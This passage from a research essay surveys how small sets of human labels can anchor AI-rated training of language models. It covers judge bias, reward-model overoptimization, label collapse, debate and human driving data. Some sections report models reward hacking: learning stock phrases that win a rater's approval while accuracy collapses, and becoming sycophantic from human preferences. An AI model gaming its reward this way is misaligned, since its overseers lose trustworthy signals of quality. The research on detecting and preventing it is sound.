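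The designer could instead try to correct each grade for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps only when people don't share the preference. In one set of machine-written summaries, people also rated longer ones higher, and removing the judge's preference for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Trusted labels can show whether length is a bias or a sign of quality, but the raters may have other biases that nobody has thought to measure.

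The corrected average is still useful for deciding whether to continue training. When accuracy begins to fall while the reward keeps rising, a fresh sample can reveal a large enough fall. With 200 independent checks on each of two versions, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4 points, so the checks would probably detect a fall of ten points but not a fall of two.

### Why the sample must be random

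If people check only the answers on which the raters disagree, they can misjudge how much the raters overrate answers overall. Suppose the raters disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 answers and overrate those by 30 points and the other 9,000 by 10. The average gap is 12 points, but a person who checked only the disputed answers would find a gap of 30 and put the approval rate at 50%. That person would also miss every mistake that all the raters share.

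The designer can check some statements more often than others, but must know each one's chance of being checked and correct for it. Zarkoob and colleagues' scheme checks "bad" grades almost three times as often as "good" ones. To use those checks for measurement, the designer would have to give each checked "good" grade almost three times the weight of a checked "bad" one.

A community shouldn't measure its raters' error with the same labels it used to train them. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the predictions to be independent of the labelled data. If E trained on the 200 human grades until it reproduced all of them, the measured gap would be zero, even if E still misjudged thousands of other answers. A community that uses human checks both to reward its raters and to measure them should therefore keep a separate sample for each purpose.

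Random selection can't correct errors in the labels. If the graders check the Rome essays too quickly, the method accurately estimates how hurried graders would label all of them.

### Why the sample must be renewed

The 12-point gap applies to the answers the community was giving when the person checked them, and training changes those answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reuse old labels after some kinds of change. For example, if the share of history questions doubles but the answers to each kind of question stay the same, the designer can give the checked history answers more weight.

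Old labels can also be reused if the share of good answers changes but good and bad answers each look the same as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues relied on this when they used labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014. The share of plankton in the images had changed, but the plankton hadn't adapted to the classifier. Reusing labels is riskier for a model trained on raters' grades, because the model adapts to the raters, which can change what its good and bad answers look like.

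Suppose the AI raters' approval rate rises from 80% to 90% after more training. Subtracting the old 12-point gap gives an estimate that 78% of answers are good. If the raters still approve the same shares of good and bad answers as in the old sample, the estimate is 87%. But if the answerers have only learned phrases that the raters like, the true share could still be 68%, which would widen the gap to 22 points. The AI grades are the same in all three cases, so only new human checks can show which one is correct.

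Raters can become less accurate even if nobody trains against them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers to mathematics problems from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' answers, depending on the judge and the training method. On those same answers, judges trained on the newer models did 0.3 to 7.6 points better than judges trained on the older ones.

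## How many human labels keep training on course, and which ones

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few human judgements could steer a lot of training, years before anyone trained groups of language models on one another's ratings. Agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of their behaviour. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and supplied the reward for everything nobody had watched.

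With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward for each task. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. One robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues needed human comparisons throughout training, but fewer as it went on. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. They lowered the rate of new comparisons in inverse proportion to the time already spent training, so each doubling of the training time required about the same number of new comparisons.

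### The limits of a fixed set of labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises too strongly for a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, rose at first and then fell.

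When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the true reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, α is the rate of improvement at the start and β is how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β times the logarithm of d.

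More labels gave a higher peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, although adding new ones until there were four times as many helped substantially. These reward models were versions of GPT-3, so the minimum may differ for a current model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of labels. In their model, the gain can't exceed

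σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further training on the same labels can't raise the limit. The limit also grows very slowly with M. If the other constants are ignored, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

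The proof assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers that weren't compared, which is too pessimistic for a real reward model. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln M. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. These experiments again used a large model in place of people.

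### True answers for 1% of the problems

The experiments on AI raters used far fewer labels. When Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on a rater's approval alone, the model's accuracy eventually collapsed. They then repeated the training with the rater still supplying every reward, but for some of the school mathematics problems they put the correct answer in the rater's prompt before asking whether the solution was correct.

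Accuracy stayed stable when the answer was shown for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it was shown for 1%. The training set, GSM8K, has about 7,500 problems, so 1% is about 75 in each pass.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the rater's idea of what is correct. They tested this with one model, on problems whose answers are whole numbers.

### Random labels that didn't prevent collapse

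Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that training could fail even with far more labels. They trained Qwen3 models on 17,398 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each and using the majority answer as the label. The models' accuracy improved, then fell sharply. Before the fall, each round of training had been producing less accurate labels for the next.

To test whether the wrong labels were responsible, the researchers used the answer key to leave out every problem where the majority answer was wrong. Training then remained stable. The result is good evidence that the wrong labels were the cause, but the method isn't a practical remedy because it requires the answer to every problem.

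They next replaced a limited number of wrong labels with true answers. Replacing a random selection of them didn't prevent collapse. The test favored random selection, because it used true answers only on problems where the majority was wrong. A designer without an answer key would waste some on problems where the majority was already right.

### How much a true answer changes the update

Wang and colleagues then chose problems by how much a true answer would change the training. Their measure, the Corrective Advantage Gap, compares the GRPO advantages that the answers get from the true label, Aᵢ, with those they get from the majority label, Ãᵢ:

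gap = √(Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

The table calculates the gap for groups of four answers to the clock question, where 22 is correct.

| Sampled answers | Advantages from the true answer | Advantages from the majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 24, 24, 24 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | 4.00 |
| 22, 23, 24, 24 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | 3.55 |
| 23, 24, 24, 24 | all 0 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | 2.00 |
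| 24, 24, 24, 24 | all 0 | all 0 | 0 |
| 22, 22, 22, 24 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 0 |

In the first group, the majority label rewards every wrong answer and penalizes every right one, so a true answer is most valuable there. In the third group, none of the model's answers is right, so the true answer would stop it from learning "24" but couldn't teach it "22".

A unanimous group gets a gap of zero even if every answer is wrong. Labeling that group would not help the next update, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. But a community that requests labels only where the gap is large will miss the mistakes all its members make. It still needs random checks to find those mistakes and a different kind of training, such as showing the model a worked solution, to correct them.

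### Choosing labels without the answer key

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues built a method called CARE to predict it. Small classifiers look at the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how the votes are split. For each batch of problems, CARE does three things:

- It keeps the majority labels that look most reliable, on 10% or 25% of the problems, depending on the model.
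- It buys true answers for the 20% of problems where it expects the largest gap.
- It drops the remaining problems from that update.

The classifiers learn from the true answers as CARE obtains them. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, in percent. The "largest gap" version used the answer key to find the largest gaps. Both it and the random version kept the majority labels on the remaining problems.

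| Model | Untrained | Majority labels only | 20% true, random | 20% true, largest gap | CARE | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.89 | 23.18 | 22.86 | 22.76 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.72 | 32.03 | 32.15 | 34.95 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.39 | 36.52 | 35.46 | 39.51 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

Random true answers added almost nothing to majority training, and lowered the score for two of the three models. The choice of labels made a larger difference on logic puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.3% with majority labels, 29.6% with random true answers, 71.4% with labels chosen by largest gap, and 85.3% with CARE.

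CARE beat the version given the exact gaps, so its advantage can't come only from choosing the right problems to label. It also discards most of the unreliable majority labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the majority-labelled problems from the other methods' mathematics training, all of those methods improved, including the one given true answers for randomly chosen problems. For a community with few human labels, discarding doubtful labels may therefore be as useful as choosing which ones to check.

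### Why the two results differ

One experiment needed true answers for only 1% of the problems, while the other collapsed even with many more. Several differences between the experiments probably matter, but nobody has tested them one at a time.

The first experiment used easier problems. Chu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve most GSM8K problems, but it started at 14.72% on the harder tests in the second experiment. When a model trains on hard problems, the majority answer is wrong more often, so the true answers must outweigh more errors.

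The failures also differed. Rentschler and Roberts' model had learned stock phrases that won approval on any problem. If those phrases don't win approval when the rater knows the answer, a few such problems can discourage the model from using them on any problem. A correct answer to one problem does less to fix a wrong majority answer on another, because the two mistakes may be unrelated.

The reward formulas may matter most. Suppose that late in training the stock phrases have raised the rater's approval to between 0.90 and 0.99 on every problem it can't answer. The reward is the logarithm of the approval, so the best and worst solutions to such a problem differ by only about 0.1. On a problem the rater can answer, it might give a right solution 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference of 4.6. Rentschler and Roberts don't divide by the standard deviation, so this problem could affect training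 nearly 50 times as much as one of the others. Wang and colleagues do divide by it, so every problem with both rewarded and unrewarded answers gets advantages of the same overall size, whether or not its label is true.

If this explanation is right, a designer could increase the effect of a few labels by giving them more weight, but any wrong label would then do more damage.

### Is it best to label uncertain cases?

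The evidence is mixed on whether to ask people about the cases where the models are least sure. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. When Wang and colleagues obtained true answers for the problems with the most scattered votes, scores stayed within a point of those from ordinary majority training on all three models.

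Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had better results with a more elaborate method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and the method uses these estimates to choose which two answers to compare. It updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance.

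Some of this tenfold saving comes from comparing the policy's latest answers rather than from choosing uncertain ones, which is consistent with the Pong result. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. Their "human" choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

### When the labels come from people

The true answers in both experiments on AI-generated labels came from answer keys. Labels from human experts can be less reliable. For example, historians grading essays on the fall of the Roman Republic can get tired, disagree with each other or be misled by a confident essay.

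Disagreement mostly makes labels less efficient. Christiano and colleagues compared people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human comparisons were at least half as useful as the program's, but more useful on only one task. On Atari games, the program's comparisons often worked about as well as human ones even when there were 40% fewer of them. The researchers blame this on labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work.

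Research proposals are much harder to judge than video clips. If the researchers in *TASTE* made independent errors, their 53% agreement before discussion would mean that each picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. By the formula for randomly reversed rewards, training on such labels would push towards the better proposals only a quarter as strongly as training on perfect labels. More labels could make up for this if the errors are independent.

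Collecting more labels doesn't help when people all make the same mistake. Rentschler and Roberts cite evidence that human preference data makes models sycophantic, because people often reward agreement.

Sometimes people can't see what they need to judge. The robots' original reward penalized using too much force at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because force isn't visible in a video. With human feedback, their agent also never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Graders have the same difficulty with a proof or a long essay when they can follow each sentence but not the whole argument.

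### Getting more from one judgement through debate

Debate is one way to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one won. Suppose C defends its essay on Rome and B objects that a quotation in it is made up. The historian then only has to look up that quotation instead of checking every claim. This works if B finds the flaw and can explain it, and if C can't convince the historian that the flaw isn't there.

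*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser makes its case. The judges were people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, who assessed factual claims about it. With debate, these human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Language models told to take on the beliefs and backgrounds of particular people were right 78.5% of the time.

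Despite that result, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about replacing the human judges with models. A model can be more accurate than people on one set of claims and still be worse at revising its judgments in response to a good argument. For a community, the ability to revise matters more, because the judge's main job is to catch mistakes that the raters already share.

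None of this shows how many labels debate would save. Finding out would take a training experiment that compares the same number of human verdicts with and without debate.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

People can also give examples of good behavior rather than grading it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on roads shared with copies of themselves. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Cars trained this way learned to drive safely among their copies, but drove fast, cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps.

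The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They froze it and trained the cars with a KL penalty that grew when a car gave little probability to the actions the imitator would take. The cars practised for the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving.

The table shows how the cars did among replays of real traffic. The imitation model in the last row learned almost entirely from human driving, without practising among copies of itself.

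| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data added little. The cars left the road slightly more often, but they kept longer distances and gave way at junctions. A score for how closely they resembled human drivers rose from 0.680 to 0.725 and didn't rise further with more data. The other drivers in these tests were recordings that couldn't react, so the results don't establish how the cars would do among real people.

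The experiment suggests that a small set of human conversations might keep a language community from drifting into private jargon. The simulator already gave the cars a reliable reward for arriving safely, so the human data only had to show which of many safe driving conventions people follow. But the conversations wouldn't give members a reliable reward for correctly explaining the fall of the Roman Republic, and no simulator provides one.

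Language models also start closer to people than these cars did, because they were trained on vast amounts of human writing. A little extra human data can still help them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds human examples to R-Zero, in which an asker writes questions and majority votes supply the labels. The asker is given up to five human-labelled questions as examples before it writes its own, and the answerer trains on a mixture of human and generated questions.

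| Average over nine reasoning tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better with 5% of the human examples than General-Reasoner did with all of them, but the smaller one remained well behind. Yu and colleagues also changed how the system chooses questions and gave the asker some preliminary training, so the human examples may not account for the whole gain over R-Zero. They also list SPICE, which takes its questions and answers from a large collection of documents. It scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one, so existing human writing may partly replace new human labels.
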